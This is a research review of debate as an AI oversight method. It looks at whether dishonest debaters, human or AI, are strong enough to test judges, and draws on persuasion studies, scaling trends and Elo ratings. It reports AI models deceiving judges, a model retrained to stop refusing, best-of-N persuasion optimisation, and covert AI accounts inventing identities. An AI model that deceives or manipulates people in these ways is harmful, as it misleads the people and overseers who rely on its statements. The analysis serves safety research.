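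The consultancies are more informative about the attackers. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 13% of the time when it lied. Judges did better when GPT-4 was lying (87%) than when it was telling the truth (74%), perhaps because a clumsy lie gives the liar away, while an honest consultant has no equally clear way to prove its honesty. An experiment with GPT-4 alone would therefore have underestimated how often a skilled lone liar can fool these judges. The 40% and 13% figures each come from only a few dozen sessions, but the difference is large, and the main thing that changed was the attacker.

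The experimenters reviewed the debates that the judge got wrong and found that in 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. This suggests that better debaters would make the judge more accurate. But an honest debater's mistakes are much easier to spot than a liar's. Anyone who has read the story can point to the passage the honest debater should have quoted. To show that the liar missed a chance, someone has to invent a better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the opponent could have refuted it.

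Michael and colleagues acknowledge that strong dishonest strategies may exist that would break debate at equilibrium, and that their debaters may have failed to find them or given up too easily. If so, part of the 84% reflects mistakes by the dishonest debaters. They think finding out will require putting much more pressure on debaters to win, which may be practical only with AI systems that debate well.

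The debaters in this study had fairly little practice at deceiving judges. In the reported sessions, they were assigned to argue for the wrong answer about 200 times in total, or 10 or 11 times per participant. Some had years of experience in competitive debate, but judges there aren't trying to work out who is lying about a story.

### Models that argued badly for false answers

In 2024, several of the same researchers tried to test debate across a wider gap in expertise. They asked people who could not program to say which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, with the help of language models that either debated or acted as consultants. Two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies, led them to drop the project in that form.

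In the first pilot, one function counted how many sentences in a text began with the word "I". The text was "Hello world", so the correct answer was 0. GPT-4 Turbo, assigned to defend the answer 1, told the judge that the function had an "abstract evaluative condition" and described its metaphorical analysis of sentence beginnings. In another session, a debater admitted that its own answer was implausible.

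For the second pilot, the researchers chose harder questions and switched to Claude 3 Opus. This model refused to help whenever the prompt hinted at lying, so they had to remove every explicit instruction to mislead the judge. They also gave the dishonest side a doctored record of the program's execution to argue from. The dishonest side still made obvious mistakes, and a consultant once claimed that 14 is less than 5. The models arguing for the right answer also made too many errors on these harder questions.

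The researchers did not count this as a failure of debate, and their reasoning is useful for any test of a judge. A consultant that lies to a complete novice, with no opponent to object, ought to succeed fairly often. If the consultant doesn't, it is too weak for the test, and a high score in the debates would be little evidence of how judges cope with good liars.

### Newer models and judges with opinions

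Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used a more recent model, GPT-4o, as debater and consultant on claims about COVID-19, and gave it relevant sources to cite. Half of the 68 judges had mainstream views about the pandemic and half had sceptical ones. They took part in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

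The average for consultancy again combines honest and dishonest advice. In 140 sessions, a judge began with the right answer and met a consultant who argued for the wrong one, and the judge ended up wrong in about half of them. If we include the sessions where the judge already believed the falsehood, accuracy with a false consultant fell from 61% to 37%. So GPT-4o passes the check that the code debaters failed, but it isn't necessarily a better liar than the students at New York University. The questions and judges were different, and many of the judges in this experiment were wrong to begin with. The subject may also have helped GPT-4o, because a debater can mislead people about a disputed medical claim by quoting real studies selectively, whereas a false account of what a program does has to contain a definite error.

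In its attacks, GPT-4o used a fairly narrow range of persuasion strategies. Rahman and colleagues had two language models classify them, and by far the most common was presenting conflicting evidence. GPT-4o rarely built rapport, told stories or appealed to empathy, so the experiment gives little evidence about how these judges would cope with a debater that used those methods.

Carro and colleagues published the newest test with human judges in October 2026. The debater was Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost a year earlier. The questions came from ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life and exascale computing. For each question, one debater defended a true statement and the other a false one that fitted a broader misconception. On supersonic aircraft, for example, the debater defending the false statement had to argue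 that the United States only explored supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s and then abandoned it as unviable. In fact, the United States banned such flights, which restricted an existing market.

The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although the judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

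The paper's 507 human judges were spread over five experiments. The main debate result comes from 92 people and the consultancy result from 80. Of the 92, 19 switched from the false statement to the true one and four switched the other way, so the debates clearly corrected more judges than they misled. But 42% of the debate judges still chose the false statement at the end. They also started ten points lower as a group than the consultancy judges, and with groups this size, chance could easily produce the nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores.

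The dishonest debater worked under several restrictions:

- Nobody trained it against these judges or any others. It had only a prompt with the rules and its assigned position.
- It did not know what the judge believed. Carro and colleagues recorded each judge's prior beliefs but did not show them to the debaters.
- It had three turns of at most 100 words each.
- It could not respond to the judge, who read a finished transcript.
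- It had to keep to one consistent line of argument. Carro and colleagues added this rule because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position in different words. It also discourages the kind of ambiguity that worked for the liars at OpenAI.
- It could not choose which claim to argue about.

Some of these restrictions also applied to the honest debater, and removing them might help either side. Carro and colleagues say their results concern average rather than worst-case robustness, because the debaters argued for fixed statements.

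### Why an attacker may be weak

An attacker may lack the ability to build a convincing false case. This ability varies by subject, so a model that argues well from medical studies may be bad at inventing a plausible error in a program. Lack of ability can be hard to distinguish from unwillingness. Claude 3 Opus was plainly unwilling when it refused, but the claim that 14 is less than 5 could have come from poor reasoning or from training that discourages deception. Michael and colleagues could not tell which of the two made GPT-4 lie badly. They suggest that its training in helpfulness and honesty may have been the reason, and add that better prompts might have brought out more skill. Repeating the test with a version of the same model that has had no training to refuse could help separate the two explanations. If that version fools many more judges, the original had an ability it was unwilling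 to use, and a debater trained only to win might well use it.

A debater who is able and willing to lie may still lack the practice to know what works on judges. The team at OpenAI spent months trying tactics and discussing why they succeeded or failed. The prompted models had no such experience with their judges, because nothing in the set-up let a model learn from earlier debates.

To improve with practice, a debater also needs feedback from the judge. The students saw the judge's probabilities during the debate and the final decision after it. GPT-4o could read the judge's questions, while Claude Opus 4.5 received nothing from its judges. But knowing more about the judge does not necessarily favour the liar. Rahman and colleagues also ran debates before language models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when both debaters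 knew the persona and 77.3% when neither did. This is somewhat reassuring, but those debaters had only a description of the judge, with no record of which arguments had worked on it.

Even without practice, an attacker can improve by searching through many arguments. Irving and Askell once let their human debaters take back moves to get the best possible transcript, but dropped the idea for the next debate because it took many hours. Software can draft alternatives much faster. The human-judge experiments with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 tested prompted models without this kind of search. Their results therefore measure how judges respond to the arguments these models happened to produce, which may be much weaker than the best ones they could have found.

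## Current AI persuaders compared with skilled humans

In 2023, student debaters at New York University who argued alone for a wrong answer fooled the judge about three times as often as GPT-4 did. Models have improved a lot since then, so skilled human debaters may no longer be the best red team. Much of the newer evidence comes from research on political persuasion. Researchers in that field usually measure a persuasive effect, which is how many percentage points people's average agreement with a statement shifts compared with a control group.

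### From crowd workers to world champions

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The control group instead chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something unrelated to politics. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine.

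The AI persuaders were commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, prompted to persuade by giving information. The human persuaders came from four groups. Ordinary crowd workers were the baseline. The second group was more talented crowd workers, whom the researchers found by running a three-week tournament of 9,475 conversations among 1,154 workers and inviting roughly the top tenth. The third was 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose which policy positions the experiment would use, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. A later experiment added 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising company, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

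| Human persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's own effect was therefore about 13 points, whichever group it was up against.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to help the debaters catch up. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its prompt. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. AI's lead over the debaters narrowed from 6.0 points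 to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table comes from a different statistical model.)

An average could hide a few exceptional people, so the researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI in this analysis. Most people held only 10 to 25 conversations, and the method pulled each person's estimate towards the group's average, which made outliers less extreme. Without that adjustment, three people were more persuasive than the AI by a statistically significant margin. But if all 318 had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, about 16 would have passed the same test by chance.

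### What the ladder means for a red team

A developer who recruited attackers in this order would see the persuasive effect rise from 4.7 points to 7.2, then to 8.3 and, with coaching, to 9.7. After the first step, a lot more effort adds little persuasion. The developer might reasonably guess that the limit of how much text can persuade people is a little above 10 points, which is too low because a commercial model with a suitable prompt already reaches 13.

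Recruiting more skilled people did produce stronger attackers. The crowd workers had about a third of the AI's effect, and the debaters had nearly two thirds. Selection may not explain all of this difference, since the tournament winners were also paid better and had three hours of practice. But testing with each group would have underestimated the effect anyone could get from a model on the market, and the improvement from one group to the next did not show by how much. The AI's 13-point effect is not an upper limit either. Nobody had trained these models against the participants, and larger models or further training may do better.

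Persuasiveness also depends on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. An able model may also refuse the task, as Claude 3 Opus did in the code debates. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked several models to talk people into conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always declined.

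### Why the AI won, and when it didn't

The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether speed and length explained the AI's lead by making it wait about as long as a debater and write about as much. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way.

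The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all the groups and versions of the AI in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People seemed largely unable to notice false information. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. This suggests that judges may struggle to spot lies unaided.

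The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which of them mattered. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations in which AI argues people out of conspiracy beliefs, suggests that length alone may not matter much. Asking the AI to be concise cut its words roughly in half, from 1,226 to 588 per conversation, without detectably weakening the effect. But the concise AI still made two thirds as many claims as before, whereas the restricted AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment made only one third as many. Both results fit the idea that the claims are what persuade people. In *Just the Facts*, the effect differed clearly from the usual one only when the researchers told the AI to avoid evidence and reasoned counterargument.

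For debate, the tie may be more relevant than the lead. Debates often have strict length limits, such as the 100 words per turn that Carro and colleagues allowed, and a judge who reads a finished transcript doesn't see how quickly each side typed. Under such rules, champion debaters may still be about as strong as a prompted model. This is an extrapolation from conversations about policy, but it means that a developer shouldn't dismiss a test just because the attackers were human, and should instead ask whether the rules gave a model room to use its advantage.

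### A formal debate and a covert campaign

In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, in a format much closer to the debate game. The model faced 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates of six turns each. Five raters read each debate and picked a winner without knowing who had written which side.

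The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. With only 100 debates, the true win rate could be several points higher or lower, so the model and the humans were roughly even. Raters generally scored the model higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on convincingness, evidence and originality. They also tended to shift their views towards the side they thought had won, whether that was the model or a human.

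The gap between this draw and the AI's clear lead in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments can't be attributed to the presence of an opponent, because the model was also older and the format was different. Still, even an outdated model matched trained debaters who were free to attack everything it wrote.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report the weakest result for AI in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for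 the single open conversation.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument. A debate judge, however, must read all the arguments before deciding, so the 21-point figure is more relevant to debate than the 1-point figure.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters a great deal for elections but less for debate training, where the judge gives a verdict straight after the argument and the system learns from it even if the judge later changes their mind.

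### A persuasive effect is not an error rate

Most of these experiments are about policies or debating motions, which have no agreed right answer. Someone who changes their mind about a tax after hearing 37 claims may have been misled or may have learned something. In Hackenburg and colleagues' policy experiments, nobody asked participants to work out which claims were true, their pay did not depend on it, and nobody argued the other side.

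Even if there had been a right answer, we couldn't calculate the rate of wrong verdicts from a shift in agreement, because that rate also depends on how confident the judges were to begin with. Suppose a liar lowers every judge's confidence in the true answer by 13 points. If the judges all start at 90%, they end at 77% and still give the right verdict. If they all start at 60%, they end at 47% and all give the wrong one.

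An average shift of 13 points can also mean that most people's confidence didn't change at all and about one in eight went from complete confidence in the truth to complete confidence in the falsehood. If the same questions produce those large shifts every time, the error is systematic, but the average would be the same.

The ranking of attackers may not carry over either. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, citing *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which measured both. Conversations packed with information were the most effective at changing opinions but less effective at getting people to act. In their own fourth experiment, they therefore gave the AI a different prompt, about what a donation achieves, and compared it with professional canvassers raising money for Save the Children.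 Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. The AI won again, but with different tactics, and the best tactics for fooling a judge could differ from both.

### Experiments with a right answer

Two experiments more closely resemble judging. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid people to answer ten two-choice quiz questions correctly. Some chatted with a partner who tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, chosen at random. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, who earned money for succeeding. The quiz takers knew that the partner's input "may or may not be helpful", so they were in roughly the same position as a judge in a consultancy.

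People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when a human partner argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1% when Claude did. This order is the reverse of the one found at New York University. But the human partners were crowd workers who wrote about 14 words per chat, compared with Claude's 70, so the result doesn't show that Claude would have been more persuasive than a practised debater.

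The quiz takers also became harder to fool. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders at getting people to follow its advice, and lost about a point of that lead with each question. The decline was clear only when it argued for wrong answers. After people had seen through one of its lies, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. A judge with some experience may therefore do better than a first encounter suggests. But this Claude had to lie on about half the questions. A debater that lied only when it expected to succeed would get caught less often and keep more of the judge's trust.

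In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants decided how much to invest and then picked one of two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. One fund would leave them with more money whatever the market did, but working out which one took some care. A chatbot based on GPT-5 mini raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund, and lowered it by 29.3 percentage points when it promoted the worse one.

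In another version, the chatbot came from the participant's bank, and participants knew the bank gained if they followed the chatbot's advice. This did not weaken the chatbot's influence. When it promoted the worse fund, it cut correct choices by 13.6 points more than paid human advisers did. Those advisers were laypeople. In an exploratory comparison with people who said they worked as financial advisers, the gap was smaller but remained.

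Debate judges also know that each debater wants to win, but that knowledge may not protect them much. Knowing the chatbot's motive did little to help the bank's customers, and in *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. A more informative warning may work better, since *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports some benefit from teaching people about AI.

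Prompted models shifted people further than paid humans did in conversations about policy, in a quiz and in a choice between funds. The models' advantage therefore holds for questions with right answers as well as for opinions, and a developer can no longer treat skilled humans as the upper limit for persuasion by text. But the size of the effect varies by task. The same kind of attacker that shifts opinion by 13 points can lower accuracy by 15 points in a quiz and by 29 in a choice of funds, and there is no reason to expect any of these figures in a debate about whether a piece of AI research is sound.

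The quiz and the fund experiment both lack an opponent. Costello and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on how much one might help. They found no consistent advantage for the truth when a model argued alone. The model could substantially raise people's belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it, but a later correction reversed the increase. An honest debater apparently can't rely on the truth being more persuasive in itself, but may be able to rely on having a chance to reply. In a debate, however, the dishonest debater can also answer the correction, which the model in that experiment could not do.

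Carro and colleagues tested a recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, against an opponent on questions with known answers, but they didn't test human debaters. We therefore can't tell from their results whether the model was better at defending false answers than a champion debater would have been. To find out, someone would have to give both the same false answers to defend, before the same judges and against the same honest opponent.

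## Extrapolating from trends in persuasive power

A developer who tests a judge with today's best persuader still has to guess how much better the next debater will be. For many AI abilities, researchers predict future performance by plotting current performance against model size or training compute and extending the trend line. Two large studies have fitted such trend lines for political persuasion.

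### Single messages and model size

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, had 24 language models write 720 short messages on ten American policy issues, and measured the messages' effect on opinion in an experiment with 25,982 people. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values it learns in training. A model of average size (about 38 billion parameters) moved opinion by 5.8 points. The effect rose with the logarithm of size, so each tenfold increase in size added about 2.9 points.

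The researchers described this as sharply diminishing returns. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the leading models they tested, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters. But although each extra billion parameters adds less and less, each tenfold increase adds the same amount, and developers tend to scale models up by multiples. If they made models ten times larger every three years, this trend would imply a steady gain of about one point a year.

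Another finding also suggested a plateau. When the researchers adjusted for whether each message was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side, model size no longer made a significant difference. The leading models already had perfect scores on these criteria, so making them larger could not raise their scores. The researchers estimated a ceiling of about 12 points for single messages, but added that models trained to persuade might exceed it.

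Several of the same researchers then tested conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 200-word messages from GPT-4o and the larger GPT-4.5 each moved people by about 7 points. In conversation, the two models were 41% and 52% more persuasive. The 2024 trend line therefore predicted the effect of single messages fairly well, but nobody could have used it to predict how much a change of format would add.

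Both formats are relevant to debate. A judge who reads a finished transcript, as in Carro and colleagues' experiment, is much like someone reading a message, while a judge who can question the debaters is closer to having a conversation.

### Ten and a hundred times the compute

The *Levers* study tested 19 models with 76,977 British participants across 707 political issues, in conversations that averaged about nine minutes. Pretraining the largest model took roughly 64,000 times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest, although the figures for commercial models are outside estimates.

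After this initial stage, developers train their models further, which is called post-training, and usually keep the details secret. To separate the effect of post-training from that of size, the researchers gave a group of open models identical post-training. The table shows the slope for each group, with 95% intervals in brackets, and twice that slope, which is the gain from 100 times as much compute.

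| Models | Gain from 10 times the compute (points) | Gain from 100 times the compute (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.1) | 3.2 (2.1 to 4.3) |
| Models with identical post-training | 1.8 (1.4 to 2.3) | 3.7 (2.8 to 4.5) |
| Models tuned by their developers | 0.3 (−1.2 to 1.9) | 0.6 (−2.4 to 3.7) |

These intervals are too narrow for a forecast about any particular model. They cover uncertainty about the slope, but not the possibility that the line bends or how far individual models fall from it. For example, Grok 3 used about 12 times as much compute as GPT-4o, by outside estimates. The line for all models would put it 1.7 points ahead, but it was 2.7 points behind the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

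That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version of the same model in a direct comparison. Both versions were thought to be the same size, so the difference presumably came from post-training. On the trend line for all models, a 3.5-point gain would take about 160 times as much compute.

Later summaries make the trend look firmer than this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a gain of around 1.8 points per tenfold increase, which is the figure for models with identical post-training. It notes that the figure comes from one study and that evidence about future gains is limited. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents the *Levers* data and describes persuasiveness as increasing with scale among commercial models too. The fitted line for those models rises slightly, but the data are also compatible with a fall. A debater trained by a leading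 company would belong to this group, for which size predicts persuasiveness least well.

### Checking the line against 2026

In mid-2025, someone who started from GPT-4.5's effect of 10.5 points and used the line for all models would have forecast 12.1 points with ten times the compute and 13.7 with a hundred times. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured an average effect of about 13.9 points for AI in experiments with elite debaters and other human persuaders.

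Much of this apparently rapid progress may come from differences between the experiments. The 2025 models each used one of eight persuasion strategies, chosen at random, while the 2026 models all used the most successful of the eight, providing facts and evidence. In 2025, models told to use that strategy were 2.3 points more persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive. The 2026 conversations were also about five minutes longer and covered only the ten issues the debaters had picked. Unlike the 2025 control group, the one in 2026 had to chat with an AI about another subject.

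The March 2025 version of GPT-4o already had an average effect of 11.8 points across all eight strategies. With the best strategy and the 2026 conditions, its effect might have been close to 13.9 points. We can't tell from the two averages how much the models themselves improved.

Running an old model alongside the new ones would give a better answer. Chen and colleagues did this on a small scale by including Grok 4 in both of their experiments, in August and November 2025. Grok 4 changed the share of people who supported a minimum wage policy by 12.7 points in the first experiment and 10.7 in the second, even though it was nominally the same model. The second experiment had a different design, in which the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view.

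We can allow for this by comparing each model with Grok 4. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok 4 grew from 3.2 points with Sonnet 4 to 6.0 with Sonnet 4.5. Gemini's lead grew from 1.4 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 2.9 with Gemini 3. GPT-4.1 was 1.0 point behind Grok 4, while GPT-5 was 3.8 points ahead. Immigration, the other issue tested, showed the same pattern. The margins of error on these leads may be as large as three or four points, so this is only weak evidence that newer models are more persuasive. It also doesn't show whether the cause was size, post-training or something else. Chen and colleagues credit recent gains in general capability, partly because an older Claude model did no better than human-made persuasion in a similar earlier experiment.

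### Training and prompts that shift the line

The *Levers* study also tested training aimed specifically at persuasion. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o tried to persuade people, and used them to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how far a reply will shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method is called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of drafts.

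Best-of-N raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which used about 50 times as much compute. The small and large open models in this test gained an average of 2.3 points, while commercial models gained only 0.6. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' drafts may have been more alike, which left the reward model with less to choose from. They also think the method could do better, since it only compared drafts written under the same strategy.

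The researchers also trained the open models to imitate the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, but this had no significant effect. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found nearly the opposite with another version of Llama 3.1 8B. In their experiment, 835 Americans read texts on ten divisive issues. Training the model on examples of persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.3 standard deviations. Then training it to prefer more persuasive arguments over less persuasive ones added almost nothing.

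The two studies differ too much for us to know which kind of training works best. Dalmiere and colleagues used written texts instead of conversations, had far fewer participants, and started from a model they had first trained on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing. But both studies found a way to make a model more persuasive without making it larger.

Prompts can also shift the trend line, and the best prompt for one model may work poorly for the next. Chen and colleagues tested newer models with the facts-and-evidence prompt that had worked best in *Levers*. It slightly raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect, from 17.4 to 20.3 points, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. A red team that used GPT-5 with the best prompt from the previous study would have measured only about half of its persuasive effect. The 2026 experiments with elite debaters used this type of prompt for every model, so some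 of those models may have been more persuasive with a different one.

To estimate what all these methods could achieve together, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations of model, prompt, training and personal information. The effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination in the study. If size were the only thing that could change, the line for all models implies that a gain of 6.5 points would take about 12,000 times as much compute. (This exaggerates the contribution of prompts and training somewhat, because the average includes some weak models.)

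### More persuasive and less accurate

The changes that made models more persuasive in *Levers* often made them less accurate. *Levers* used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of each one. The model's ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, it rated 81% of the claims as accurate.

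The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. When the researchers told the March version to focus on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. Best-of-N selection lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points in the open models. Training on successful conversations raised those models' accuracy by 4.9 points but had no significant effect on persuasion.

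Among models with identical post-training, however, larger ones were more accurate as well as more persuasive. Commercial models did not show this pattern. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, a higher share than for the much older GPT-3.5.

The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across the study, once they controlled for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate ones did not predict a larger persuasive effect. The most likely explanation is that models became less careful as they tried to fit more claims into a conversation.

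This may not hold for debaters who defend false answers. Most of the policy positions in *Levers* had real evidence on their side, so a model had little to gain from inventing more. Conspiracy theories have much less evidence, and Costello and colleagues found that telling models to give only accurate information sharply reduced their ability to promote such theories. A dishonest debater is in a similar position and may need to make false claims to win.

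If so, more persuasive debaters would also give an honest opponent more false claims to expose. Nobody argued the other side in *Levers*, so the study can't show how much such an opponent would help a judge who misses the false claims unaided.

### Forecasting a debater from these trends

There is a reasonable case for using the trend. A straight line fitted the *Levers* data as well as a curve did over a very wide range of model sizes, with no sign of a sudden jump. The slope is also modest, so if the trend continues, a developer who tests a judge against each new model should not see a huge change in persuasive power from one to the next.

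Hackenburg and colleagues also cite theories of communication that suggest hard psychological limits to persuasion. Rating scales limit how much persuasion can be measured, since someone who already agrees at 80 out of 100 can rise by only 20 points. Results from other studies don't point to rapid growth either. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 models, though it had only three to five results for each group.

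These arguments support a narrow forecast that a larger model, trained and prompted in the same way and used in the same format, will probably have a slightly higher average effect than the last one. But debate training changes the method, since it rewards a model for winning over a judge. The effect of best-of-N is a closer guide to the effect of debate training than the effect of size is, and the study gives no slope for best-of-N. We don't know what would happen with ten times as many recorded conversations, or if the model learned directly from its wins and losses. UK AISI also expects future gains to come more from better post-training than from larger models.

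Extrapolating from a better variable than size has the same problem. In *Levers*, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted persuasion, with each additional claim associated with a gain of 0.3 points. Starting from the average of 5.6 claims and 9.4 points, this predicts an effect of about 14 points at 22 claims. The most persuasive combinations made about that many claims and reached 15.9. But the AI in the 2026 experiments made about 37 claims per conversation, for which the same line predicts nearly 19 points, and the measured effect was about five points lower. The experiments differed too much for this to be a strict test, but it suggests that extra claims eventually add less. In a debate with a word limit, a model could not make 37 claims and would have to become more persuasive in some other way.

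A model may also find tactics that the experiments never allowed. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, compares two measurements of GPT-4o based on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In OpenAI's own evaluation, paid raters judged its arguments to be better than about 78% of human ones. Researchers in Zurich later let it post on the forum covertly, and it ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. The two results aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. But the accounts in the covert study also invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, a tactic that an ordinary laboratory study would not permit. Linch thinks we understand AI's abilities in persuasion much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.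 Forecasts for GPT-4o's successors will be even more uncertain than our estimates for GPT-4o itself.

A small shift in attitude can also reverse a close verdict, so limits on the average shift are less reassuring for judges than they sound. If today's model would leave a judge 52% confident in the true answer, the further 3.2 points forecast for 100 times the compute would make the judge choose the false one. In the 2026 experiments, where the average effect was about 13 points, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI.

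Individual arguments also vary widely around these averages. In the 2024 study, the effects of individual messages had a standard deviation of 3.4 points after allowing for the model and the issue. Some of this spread probably came from small models that failed to write a coherent argument. If we ignore this and assume a normal distribution, the best of 12 messages would be about 5.6 points more persuasive than the average one, and the best of 100 about 8.6 points. Going by the study's slope, a model would need to be nearly a thousand times larger for its average message to gain 8.6 points.

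These figures assume a persuader that always picks its best message. The reward model in *Levers* picked from 12 to 20 drafts and gained far less, particularly with commercial models, but it was trained only on records of other people's conversations.

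## Whether stronger debaters make judges more or less accurate

Most persuasion experiments measure how far one side can move people when nobody argues back. In debate training, one model can play both sides, so whatever makes the liar more persuasive also strengthens its honest opponent. If true answers are easier to defend than false ones, judges should become more accurate as debaters improve, and a test with today's weaker debaters would underestimate a judge's later accuracy. This is the main argument for optimism about the attacker-strength gap. Since 2024, researchers have tested it by varying the debaters' strength and measuring the judge's accuracy, almost always with language models as judges.

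### Measuring a debater's strength

Most of these studies grade debaters with the Elo rating, which comes from chess. Pairs of debaters argue over the same questions, swapping sides, and the experimenters count how often the judge picks each one. They then choose ratings so that the difference between two debaters predicts their results:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

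A debater 100 points ahead should win 64% of the time, and one 400 points ahead should win 91%. The calculation uses only the judge's verdicts, so it works even when nobody knows the right answers.

If the experimenters know the answers, they can give each debater two ratings, one for defending the truth and one for lying. When a debater faces a copy of itself, the judge is right if the truthful copy wins, so the judge's accuracy depends only on the gap between the two ratings. If the rating for defending the truth is 190 points higher, the judge is right 75% of the time.

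Suppose training then adds 300 points to the truthful rating and 260 to the lying one. The gap widens to 230 points and accuracy rises to 79%, even though the debater has become a much better liar. If the gains were swapped, the gap would shrink to 150 points and accuracy would fall to 70%. The debater's average rating rises by 280 points in both cases, so knowing only that debaters will get stronger isn't enough to predict whether accuracy will rise or fall.

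### Debates about a hidden story

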